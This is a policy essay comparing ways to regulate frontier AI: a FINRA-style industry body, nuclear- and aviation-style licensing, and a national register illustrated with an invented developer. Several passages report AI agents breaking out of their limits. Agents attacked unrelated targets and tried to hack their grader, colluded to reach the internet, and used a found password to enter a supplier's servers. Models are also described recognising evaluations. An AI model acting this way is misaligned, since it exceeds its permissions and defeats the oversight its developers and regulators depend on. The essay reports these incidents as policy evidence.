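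Foreign competition would also remain. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivals more expensive American ones. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. An American body could require Moonshot to pass the same tests before selling in the United States, so American developers would not be at a disadvantage at home. It could not impose those tests in other countries, and Kahn notes that it would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own use.

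### Antitrust

An agreement among competitors to limit what they sell can be illegal even if they have good motives. An engineers' association argued that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. AI developers could probably share a method for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. An agreement that none of them would release a new model before March would be much riskier legally, since it would deprive customers of products and could keep prices up.

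Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety work. Until it does, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect them from antitrust claims. The government could then limit its AI purchases to companies that met the resulting standards.

An antitrust exception would need clear limits. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange could be liable under antitrust law for making its members cut off a Texas dealer's telephone lines without giving him a hearing, even though federal law required the exchange to regulate its members. The hardest case for AI is Hassabis's suggestion that the body might coordinate a slowdown in development. If Congress wanted to allow that, it should explicitly authorize it and require a government agency to approve each slowdown, because the companies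 could profit from one whether or not it made anyone safer.

### Capture with a dozen members

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen. Each would have great political influence. Thomas argues that a small membership would also help, because the supervisor and the public could watch every member closely, whereas Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. But SEC staff had detailed complaints about Madoff and still did not check his trades, so having few companies to watch would not be enough.

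In April, Thomas proposed a board seat for every member company. By July the plan had changed to elected industry governors and an independent majority. New independent governors would need support from most of the industry governors and most of the independent ones. The requirement is meant to produce governors whom the industry respects, but it would also let the industry block any candidate it expected to be tough.

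FINRA's record gives some reason for concern. Kahn reports that its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said some large brokerages find occasional fines cheaper than obeying the rules. Kahn also cites SLCG, a consulting firm, which found that FINRA did not label any brokerage "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it is not neutral, but zero is strikingly low. FINRA is also asking to give up the public majority that Thomas wants to copy.

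Big companies might also write rules that suit only them. Thomas thinks this is less of a problem in AI than it is for small brokers, because training a frontier model already costs billions. But on the assumptions used earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, and the price is falling. Smaller developers would therefore soon have to join, and rules that Google could follow easily might be a serious burden for them.

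Nguyen and colleagues propose that only non-industry money fund decisions about what counts as safe. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and independent institutions would do the testing. Nguyen and colleagues compare evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. Companies would also have to promise money and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

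This would protect the rules better than an independent majority on the board, but it would give up much of what makes an SRO attractive, since the industry would no longer write its own rules. Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would provide the non-industry money.

They also warn that, unlike FINRA, a body that tested every company's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would themselves be secrets. They recommend agreeing in advance which results to publish, which to give only to the developer and which to classify. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, because people are unlikely to trust a body that studies only the dangers that companies and security agencies worry about. Google's plan has that narrow focus, since it confines the new body to the most advanced models and mostly leaves matters such as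 jobs and privacy to other laws. In response, Tech Policy Press complained that the company was helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

### Self-regulation under government control

The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, argues from FINRA's history that supervision may protect the public from capture but leave little self-regulation. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, expected the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". After repeated failures, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975. An AI body that could keep a product worth billions off the market would face the same demands for appeals and federal approval, which would slow it down.

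That objection is serious for anyone who wants an SRO for its speed, but less so for someone who mainly wants expert testers and industry funding, because an SRO could have both even under close supervision.

The Cato Institute instead proposes several private bodies under existing agencies. One for cybersecurity might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would decide which models to cover and set minimum standards for testing. Each agency would know its own subject, but the agencies would have to share a small supply of AI experts. A single model may also be good at both hacking and biology, and the combination could make it more dangerous, but no specialised body would be responsible for assessing the combined risk.

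Constitutional law is also a reason for government control, as the 2024 Alpine decision on expulsions showed. In April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge to FINRA, according to the Washington Examiner piece. The piece recommends letting a private AI body test models, investigate failures and recommend action, while a federal agency decides whether a company may release a model. It also suggests that any compulsory scheme should expire after five years unless Congress votes to renew it.

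Federal review does not answer every constitutional objection. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA enforces federal law, so the people who run it should be officers of the United States. Under the Constitution, the president must appoint such officers with the Senate's consent, though Congress can let the president alone, the courts or heads of departments appoint junior ones. FINRA's board members are not appointed in either of these ways. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made the same argument to a court in a pending case. FINRA has survived such challenges so far, but an AI body with power over a whole industry would invite new ones.

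Congress could meet this objection by letting the supervising agency appoint the board, as the SEC does for the board that inspects auditors. But Thomas wants a board that the president cannot remove, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies. A board appointed by one of those agencies would lose much of its protection from the president.

### Why the SEC is an awkward supervisor

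Bessent's reported plan would have the SEC oversee the body. No agency has more experience supervising SROs, but Thomas points out that the SEC lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The SEC could still check that the body had followed fair procedures, but it could not easily tell whether the body had made a test too easy, which is the mistake a captured regulator would be most likely to make.

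The SEC's powers over SROs also concern securities, so the SEC would probably need a new law to supervise AI developers. Congress could then choose a different agency instead. CAISI has more of the right skills, but Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months. The administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the job because he had worked for Anthropic. CAISI will find it hard to hire experts, whatever it can pay, if the administration rejects people for having worked at a leading developer.

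### Whether INPO is the closer model

An AI body would resemble INPO, the nuclear industry's peer-review body, more than FINRA in one respect. INPO has few members, and each has reason to fear an accident at another's plant. An AI equivalent might send experienced engineers to examine how a developer monitors its most capable agents.

AI developers may not share one another's risk to the same extent. When the government imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, competitors could keep selling their models, and some may have gained customers. A disaster that killed many people would probably bring restrictions on all developers, but smaller incidents can help a company's rivals.

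INPO also has the NRC's backing, which mattered at Peach Bottom, but AI developers have no such regulator. Insurance adds some pressure on nuclear companies, but Thomas notes that private insurers offer a nuclear plant only $500 million of cover, less than the $750 million or more available for a single airliner. An AI version of INPO would therefore work best as an addition to a government regulator, and FINRA is the better model for anyone who wants binding rules without first creating something like the NRC.

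Oversight of the electricity grid combines the two. Google and Thomas both mention the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body that writes binding rules for power companies under federal supervision. These companies share a danger, because a failure on one network can spread to its neighbours. In August 2003 FirstEnergy, whose subsidiary ran Davis-Besse, let power lines in Ohio touch overgrown trees, and the resulting blackout affected about 50 million people. Two years later Congress provided for compulsory rules to replace the voluntary ones the industry had relied on since 1968.

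## The proposal to license frontier AI

Licensing would let a government agency refuse permission, so a developer might have to change a finished model or keep it off the market. A self-regulatory body would instead leave much of the rule-writing to AI developers.

### Permission to do what

Suppose a developer begins a large training run in January and finishes it in May. Its engineers use the model all summer, and the company wants to sell it in September. If the law required a licence to develop a model, the company would need permission before January, but if it required a licence only for release, the company would need nothing until September, after it had paid for the training and relied on the model for months. A licence held by the company would depend on its security, staff and procedures. The company could train and sell several models under that licence, but the agency could suspend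 the licence if standards slipped.

Older regimes mix these types. A registered pathogen laboratory has something close to a company licence and needs separate approval for restricted experiments. The FAA approves an airliner's design, the factory that builds it, each aircraft and the airline. Even a prototype needs an experimental certificate before its test flights.

### The proposals

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that ordinary product rules might not be enough because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse, and models can spread quickly. The paper recommended safety standards and registration, with licensing as one possible way to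 enforce the standards.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) worked out a procedure for the largest projects, in which a developer would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment. Salvador listed several obstacles, including the difficulty of running reliable experiments on a model and of deciding what it must pass.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed aviation-style regulation of advanced AI. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares advanced models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. Under his proposal, outsiders would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

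Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework at the same time, and it resembles aviation regulation less than the essay's proposal does. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA approves it. Under the framework, a developer could release a model unless the agency intervened, which is closer to a power of recall than to a licence. An independent evaluator would review the developer's twice-yearly risk report, but would not have to finish before each release. The agency could act if a required document or evaluation was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's optional limits on this power include barring the agency from acting on its own view of the risk and requiring it to go to court.

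Altman's recent proposals draw on international nuclear oversight rather than the NRC's licensing of reactors. At a summit in New Delhi in February, he said the world may need "something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It does not license reactors and cannot close them. In July Altman again named it as a model, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Within the United States, OpenAI now opposes licensing. In its June blueprint, OpenAI said the federal evaluator should not approve or block releases, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

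The government may be moving towards licensing anyway. President Trump's June order asks companies to give officials up to 30 days to assess a model before release, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Mowshowitz, fears that testing could become a de facto licence because the order makes the process classified. OpenAI had already changed one model before release at the government's request. A formal licence with published criteria and a right of appeal would protect developers better than unwritten requests.

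### Harm that is hard to undo

Some people inside the industry support treating AI like reactors and pathogens. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes OpenAI's former safety lead, who wants releases of frontier models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

The comparison depends first on how much damage a model could do. Amodei argues that Anthropic's Mythos Preview proved that AI models can threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage because attackers have a bigger advantage over defenders. No AI model has yet caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. But Congress required licences for commercial reactors before any had melted down, so the lack of a disaster does not settle whether frontier AI should be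 licensed.

A model can spread, unlike a damaged reactor. Regulators can control plutonium by the kilogram because it is scarce and difficult to make, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could run it. Training it is much harder to hide than storing or running it, because a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months, on the assumptions used earlier for the cost of computing.

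A licence can therefore control the training of a model far more easily than the use of its copies. The FAA can ground every aircraft of a faulty design, but if an agency withdrew approval from a model with published weights, only users who chose to comply would stop using it.

### Danger before release

Merely possessing model weights is less dangerous than possessing a vial of plague, because the weights do nothing until someone runs them, while a dropped vial can infect the person handling it. But a thief can steal the weights, and a developer can use the model internally.

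The Hugging Face break-in happened during in-house testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He says other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less serious incidents. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is one executive's forecast, but the break-in itself shows that a rule that applies only when a model is released can come too late.

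The comparison with pathogens does not fit every model. A small translation model endangers nobody while it sits on a company's server. A thief gains little by stealing a model that is no more capable than one whose weights are already public. The case for controlling possession is strongest for models that would give a thief a new way to do serious harm, or that a developer runs as agents with access to other systems.

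Several proposals have moved in this direction since the summer. In September Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside each developer with much the same access as employees, so that they could check training as well as finished models. He added speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses controlling when developers may build models above a given capability. Altman told the UN Security Council that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Altman's rule would amount to requiring a licence to develop if a government agency had to accept that case before training began.

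Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. His November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Stanton thinks the new Democratic Congress could pass an AI bill, though the White House may resist it (2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Telling a safe model from an unsafe one

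The comparison with reactors is weakest on safety testing. NRC engineers can compare the predicted temperature of the metal cladding around reactor fuel with the 2,200°F limit because they know how the metal behaves as it gets hotter. AI researchers have no such limit. They can show that a model is dangerous by getting it to do something dangerous. If they fail, the model may be harmless, or they may have used the wrong prompts, and a later user may find ones that work. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often tell tests from ordinary use, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

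Even some advocates of strict AI rules acknowledge that the means of assessing risk are not yet in place. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which would treat AI much like nuclear material and pathogens, says AI has no equivalent of the hazard categories for nuclear facilities. It would give federal agencies six months to publish hazard levels and the safeguards for each. After Congress asked for a new licensing rule, the NRC took about seven years to produce it, even though the physics was well understood. Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist, but would require developers to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's blueprint explains how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how to measure risk.

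One reply is that the developer should have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Britain required offshore oil operators to write safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator looks for gaps in the argument, so it does not need a complete list of tests in advance. OpenAI now writes safety cases before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly, according to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026).

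*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments a developer could make that a model is safe. The simplest is that the model cannot do serious harm even if it tries. For a more capable model, the developer might have to show that its safeguards would stop the model, or that the model will behave well without them. Those claims are much harder to support, so unless research on testing catches up, safety cases will become less convincing as models grow more capable and the cases become more important.

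A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had missed the fire hazard. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

Licensing in stages would reduce how much the agency had to know at once. The NRC can let a new reactor run at up to 5% of full power for tests before it allows more. An AI agency could approve a training run with fixed points at which the developer must stop and test the model. It could then allow in-house use, sales to a few customers, and finally general release. The developer might then discover a fault when only a hundred companies were using the model, rather than a hundred million people. Staging works less well for open weights, because a developer who releases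 them to a few people can't be sure they will go no further.

Even with better tests, a licensing law would have to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. The agency would hold the model back if the developer must prove safety, but the model would go on sale if the agency must prove danger, as in Anthropic's framework. The law would also have to accept some risk. Altman told the Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, but an agency that applied this literally could never license anything. The NRC has a numerical benchmark for core damage, but AI has no comparable figure.

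### The cost of waiting

Dave and colleagues estimate that reviewing an advanced reactor design takes 42 months, about 6% of the working life of a reactor that may run for sixty years. A leading AI model may have a successor within six months. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a competitor could match the model after 42 months with about 1/38 of the computing power, so its developer would have little reason to complete such a long review.

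A 30-day review would take about a sixth of those six months. The developer would lose sales, and customers, including hospitals and the security teams that use models to find and repair flaws, would wait for a better product. But customers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, so delaying one release by a month would not delay all progress by a month.

Licensing the company fits this pace better, because the agency could approve the company's procedures once and then inspect how it applied them to each model. The agency could also judge some of those procedures, such as controls on who can copy the weights, more confidently than it could judge the model. But a careful company can still train a dangerous model, so it would need the agency's approval again before doing something unusually risky.

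Amodei and Altman now argue that some delay would be useful. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, spent on making models reliably do what people intend, could greatly reduce the danger. On that view, some of the delay caused by licensing would be a benefit. Licensing would not guarantee that benefit, however, since a developer could spend the wait building a more powerful successor.

### Entrenched companies and the nuclear precedent

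Licensing could also protect the companies that are already ahead. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) objected to Anderljung and colleagues' proposals, arguing that a general-purpose model, like a computer, can be used well or badly, and that no developer can guarantee its safety. Howard wanted the law to regulate harmful uses instead. He argued that if only a few approved companies and governments could work with the most powerful models, they would gain dangerous power over everyone else. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) added that when everyone depends on a few models, a single flaw can affect all users.

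In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing everyone down. Fortune (2026) reports Amodei's answer that the choice between regulation that concentrates power and the wide distribution of AI, including open models, is a false one. A proposal can serve its author's interests and still be right, but that self-interest is a good reason to look closely at whom the proposal would burden.

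Newcomers would bear most of the burden of licensing. A licensing review as expensive as an advanced reactor's, about $89 million, would add nearly two-thirds to the cost of a $140 million training run. Google could easily absorb that expense. If computing prices kept falling at the rate assumed earlier, the review would cost more than the run within three years.

Anthropic's framework avoids burdening smaller companies by exempting them. It covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. But a start-up that gave away a powerful model might fall below both financial thresholds and need no evaluator. Lawmakers could lower these thresholds to cover dangerous models that would otherwise be missed, but this would burden newcomers. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would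 reduce that burden, though a small company would still need staff to prepare the application.

Critics also fear that AI would stagnate as nuclear power did. The most relevant part of that history for AI is the cost of changing the rules during construction. A developer would face the same problem if an agency invented new tests while a finished model waited for approval. Amodei admits that a rigid list of requirements could also fail. From experience with Anthropic's own voluntary rules, he expects that minor requirements could take up 95% of the compliance work while the list omitted some of the largest risks.

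The nuclear comparison is imperfect, because weak demand also hurt reactors, whereas demand for AI is growing fast. Not everyone thinks nuclear rules are too strict, either. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that the push to supply AI with power is now undermining those rules. Aviation has grown enormously under strict licensing, although the United States has only one maker of large airliners left. The huge cost of designing an airliner probably explains much of this consolidation, and frontier AI is also expensive to develop.

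### Whether a government could do it

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and doubted that governments were ready for any of them on a large scale. They argue that a rule can fail to address the harm that prompted it, or can serve one value at the expense of another. For example, a licence based on tests for biological weapons would do nothing about a hiring program that rejects qualified women. Publishing the full test results would increase openness but reduce security.

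All four tools share some practical problems. Somebody must decide which agency is in charge, stop the rules from spreading to ordinary software, and turn words such as "safe" or "dangerous" into something staff can measure. Disclosure does little if officials cannot check what a company publishes, registration requires a definition of what must be registered, and auditors need agreed standards to give more than an opinion.

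Licensing requires all of this to work before the agency makes its first decision. Guha and colleagues also warn that it could reduce competition. They are more favourable to reporting harmful incidents and to outside audits under government supervision, because officials could learn about the risks and check companies' claims without first hiring a large expert staff.

Since the critique was published, California has shown that a state can at least require disclosure and incident reports, and New York has opened a register. Neither state has had to decide whether a model is safe. The critique is stronger against a licence for AI in general than against one that covers four dangers and perhaps a dozen developers, because the agency running the narrower scheme would have fewer boundaries to draw and fewer models to examine. That agency would still need a standard for each danger and people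 who could apply it.

An AI agency that could not hire enough specialists would be tempted to rely on developers' experts, as the FAA relied on Boeing's. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the technical checking to Boeing employees. Flight-control software that the FAA had not fully understood later pushed down the noses of two of the aircraft, which crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. Anthropic's framework would use independent evaluators instead of developers' experts. It suggests that the government could rate the evaluators and assign the best at random, so that developers could not choose the most lenient.

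## Features an AI register could take over

An agency could start a register before anyone had written a safety standard for licensing AI models, because it would only have to collect facts about developers and their models, not judge them.

### Designs for a register

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a compulsory register when governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. Developers of models at or above roughly the level of GPT-4 would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model itself. A developer that submitted a deceptive filing could lose its registration, and nobody could legally use an unregistered model.

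Hadfield and colleagues call their proposal a simple process of registration, but the ban on using unregistered models makes it stricter. Removing a model from the register would shut it out of the market, much as expulsion from FINRA shuts out a brokerage firm. They also expect the register to expose bad actors, since honest developers will file and the rest will stand out. That works only if officials have another way to find developers who did not file, such as records of chip sales.

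The 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield, is much more detailed. A developer would report:

- who it is and how to reach it
- the model's size, training compute, training data and general architecture
- whether it has published the weights
- how it protects the weights, data and code
- which tests it ran and what they found
- what the model is for, and how the company monitors it after release

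The company already has most of this information. The register would not require any particular test, and it would leave out the locations of data centres because they could help a saboteur.

McKernon and colleagues exclude licensing because they think it suits mature industries, where regulators know which precautions reduce risk. AI testing, security standards and incident reporting were all immature in 2024, so making standards compulsory would have delayed releases to enforce rules whose effects nobody understood well. This argument is still strong for safety tests but weaker for security, because organisations have long experience of controlling who can copy a valuable file.

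They would require registration only before public release, arguing that earlier filings would be unreliable and that developers never release many of the models they train. They accept that a model can do harm before release. Since an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face break-in, the timing of registration is the part of the design that most needs changing.

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) suggests an earlier trigger for reporting. Each dangerous ability would have a set of warning signs, and developers would report a sign as soon as their own tests revealed it. For example, the ability to exploit one known flaw might be an early sign of the ability to break into a bank unaided. The reports would go to government AI safety institutes, which would guard them more closely as the model approached an agreed limit. Under existing practice, developers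 often shared information at release or later. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its safety report about 12 weeks afterwards.

Later proposals differ on what to register. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have companies notify the government before each large training run. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favors regulating the company, partly because developers now do a lot of training after the initial run, which makes it hard to define a model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a plan by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach to register AI agents much as governments register companies. Each agent would get a unique identifier, and bonds and a dispute procedure would deal with agents that exceeded their registered function. This could help the victim of an agent's mistake find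 someone to sue, but it would reveal little about how a developer trains or guards its models.

The European Union already requires companies to register certain high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, in a database. According to *AICat* (2025), companies do not have to enter which AI model their system uses. If forty hiring programs used the same faulty model, officials could not use the database to find them. An AI register should therefore give each model a number that companies must quote when they register products built on it.

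### Nine features and how well they transfer

In the table, "ready" means a legislature could copy the feature almost unchanged, "adaptable" means the feature needs substantial redesign, and "doubtful" means it depends on something an AI register would lack.

| Feature | Existing model | Transfer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named responsible official | Pathogen laboratories | Ready | Any company can appoint one |
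| Signed filing with liability for falsehood | Securities | Adaptable | It works for facts but not for predictions of risk |
| Test for changes that need a new filing | Nuclear plants | Adaptable | Nobody has settled what to measure |
| Fast first notice, then full analysis | Nuclear plants | Ready | New York has enacted the first half |
| Warnings to other developers | Nuclear plants | Adaptable | Details that help developers can also help attackers |
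| Confidential and public tiers | Private funds, nuclear suppliers | Ready | State AI laws already separate the two |
| Vetting of people with access to weights | Pathogen laboratories | Adaptable | It is practical only for a small group |
| Funding by fees | FINRA, the NRC | Ready | New York will charge developers |
| Suspension short of revocation | Pathogen laboratories | Doubtful | It needs a licensing power and a safety standard |

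Naming a responsible official prevents everyone in a large company from assuming that someone else has told the regulator. New York's form lists only contacts for questions. An AI developer's official would need access to training records and security alarms, and the authority to stop a test. The main objection is that a company could appoint someone junior to take the blame, so the law should require the official to be an executive who reports to the board.

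Liability for false filings gives the executive who certifies them a reason to check them. New York already forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, according to the New York State Legislature. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets the penalty for a false entry on the registration form at only $1,000 a day until the company corrects it. The executive should certify facts, such as how much computing the company used and who can copy the weights, and the procedures that produced those facts. An estimate that the risk is low is an opinion, and a court could rarely show that it was false. A fair objection is that liability makes lawyers write vaguely and staff stop recording their doubts.

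A threshold for significant changes keeps the register up to date without requiring a full filing for every small adjustment. McKernon and colleagues propose grouping related models into families. A new version would need a full filing if it exceeded the family's previous maximum by about 20% in size, training compute, training data or a dangerous ability. Developers would only have to name other versions, and would review their entries twice a year.

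Read literally, this rule would let four successive 15% increases make a model 75% larger (1.15⁴ ≈ 1.75) without any one reaching 20%. Measuring each increase from the last complete filing would close this loophole, because two 15% increases already compound to 32%. A harder problem is that the register requires no tests, so a developer that did not test a new version for a dangerous ability would never discover that the version had crossed the threshold for that ability.

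New York leaves more to the company, whose framework must explain when a modified model needs new disclosures. The strongest objection to any numerical test is that risk can rise without more training, for example if a developer connects an unchanged model to a bank's payment system. The NRC's eight questions avoid this problem because they concern a change's effect on safety. Similar questions for AI could cover whether a change adds a dangerous ability, weakens a safeguard, gives the model access to new systems or lets more people copy the weights.

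A fast notice lets officials act during an incident, and a later analysis explains what caused it. New York's short first report gives the date, a plain description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend it later but does not have to. An AI register should make the later analysis compulsory, perhaps within the NRC's 60 days, and should cover stolen weights and near misses even if nobody was hurt. A first report as brief as New York's would not take much time, although companies may object that they know little in the first three days and have more urgent work.

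Neither report helps other developers unless someone passes on the lesson, as the accident at Three Mile Island showed. New York's Act does not provide for warnings to developers. In the July incident, OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, according to Narayan. The agents found an unintended way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. Details of how they did it would help anyone running similar tests, but also attackers. A regulator could warn registered developers privately, give them time to fix the weakness and publish the details later. But with perhaps a dozen developers, the others could often guess whose incident it was, which might discourage reporting.

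Separate confidential and public tiers let a developer give officials details that would be dangerous to publish. McKernon and colleagues would initially let the public check only whether a model is registered. A hospital could then avoid unregistered models, but the public could not check the regulator's work. Publishing most incident reports after a fixed delay, such as two years, would partly address this problem, and much of the commercial information in them would be out of date by then.

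Background checks are meant to prevent theft by insiders. McKernon and colleagues suggest these checks, along with records of who has access, for models that pose a significant risk of helping someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. An AI developer may employ thousands of people, many of them foreign, so checking everyone would be slow and could drive away valuable researchers. The checks should cover only those who can copy a complete set of weights. Software agents with access to company files need technical limits instead. Background checks can still miss dangerous insiders. Bruce Ivins had no criminal record, and a well-prepared spy might not have one either.

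Fees spare taxpayers the cost of a register and can support specialist salaries. New York will divide its office's costs among large developers, but the income is fragile because so few of them will pay. If six developers shared a $6 million budget equally and one left the state, each remaining developer's bill would rise from $1 million to $1.2 million. Developers might also press for a cheaper and weaker office. The legislature can reduce that pressure by setting the budget itself.

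Suspension gives a regulator an option between warning a company and closing it. The select agent programme can suspend part of a laboratory's registration, and an AI regulator might stop one kind of internal test while customers went on using the released model. This power would turn the register into a licence. Officials would need grounds for deciding that the test was too dangerous, and the developer would need a quick appeal.

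### A developer's first year

Suppose Tamarack, an invented developer, joins a register that has every feature in the table except suspension. Tamarack has trained a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion word fragments, which took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations by the usual rule of thumb. In January its chief operating officer signs the first filing as responsible official. The filing lists Tamarack's owners, the model's test results and the 40 people who can copy the weights, and includes a statement that someone monitors security alerts day and night.

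The regulator now knows who is responsible and roughly what the company has built. It then asks Tamarack's cloud provider for the chip rental bill. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the declared training should have taken about 83 million chip-hours, but the bill shows 104 million. Tamarack explains that one run failed and had to be restarted, and its logs show the failed run. The regulator can now trust the declared compute figure, and it knows that the project used about a quarter more computing than the finished model's training required.

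In April Tamarack trains the model further to find flaws in software. The extra training takes 10²⁵ operations, an increase of about 8%, which alone would not require a complete filing. But the regulator's questions about changes include whether the model has gained a dangerous ability, so Tamarack repeats its hacking test. The old version broke into 12 of 50 practice networks, and the new one breaks into 31. Tamarack files again before it uses the new version in-house. The regulator learns that a modest amount of training has more than doubled the model's success rate and can ask other developers whether they have seen the same thing.

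One Monday in September, Tamarack's staff discover that agents running an overnight test have found a password in a settings file and used it to enter a supplier's server. Nobody is hurt, so none of the three state laws would clearly require a report. This register covers near misses, so Tamarack sends a short notice on Wednesday. The regulator asks whether the weights have left the company, which they have not. It then asks which testing software Tamarack used and learns that it is free and popular with other developers. On Friday the regulator warns those developers without naming Tamarack, and two of them find real passwords stored in the same place.

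Tamarack's full analysis, which arrives in November, shows that the agents entered three servers, although the first notice listed only one. The monitoring system detected them within minutes but sent the alert to an engineer who was on holiday. The regulator now knows that the detection software worked and that the staffing failed. It also knows that the statement about alerts in January's filing was wrong, so it can ask what the chief operating officer did to check that statement before signing.

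By the end of the year, the regulator knows much more about Tamarack than the public does, but it still does not know whether the model is safe to sell. It also could not have stopped the September tests if Tamarack had wanted to continue them.

### Objections to having a register at all

A register that contains useful information is a target for theft. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which they attribute to hackers based in China. A thief could learn from an AI register which models are good at hacking and how each company guards its weights. Leaving out unnecessary details would limit the damage. The regulator could read the most sensitive documents at the developer's office and keep only a note of what it found. Pistillo and Stix propose classifying some information if necessary, but state officials without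 federal security clearances could not then read it.

An AI register could expose trade secrets. Even without the code, knowing how much data and computing a successful model needed could save a competitor expensive experiments. Confidentiality rules help against public records requests, but an official who took a job at a developer would still know its rivals' methods. Such moves are likely because so few people have the right expertise. The law could impose a waiting period before officials join a developer, though that would make recruiting them even harder.

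Companies might also challenge a register under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. American courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts, but are more suspicious when it requires opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess in writing how their services might harm children. The court treated the assessments as compelled speech even though California argued that they would stay confidential. A register could therefore fairly safely require an AI developer's name, computing total and incident dates, but a requirement to forecast catastrophic risk would be more vulnerable to challenge. Asking for assessments that the company has already made for its own purposes may be safer than ordering new ones, but courts have not settled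 the point.

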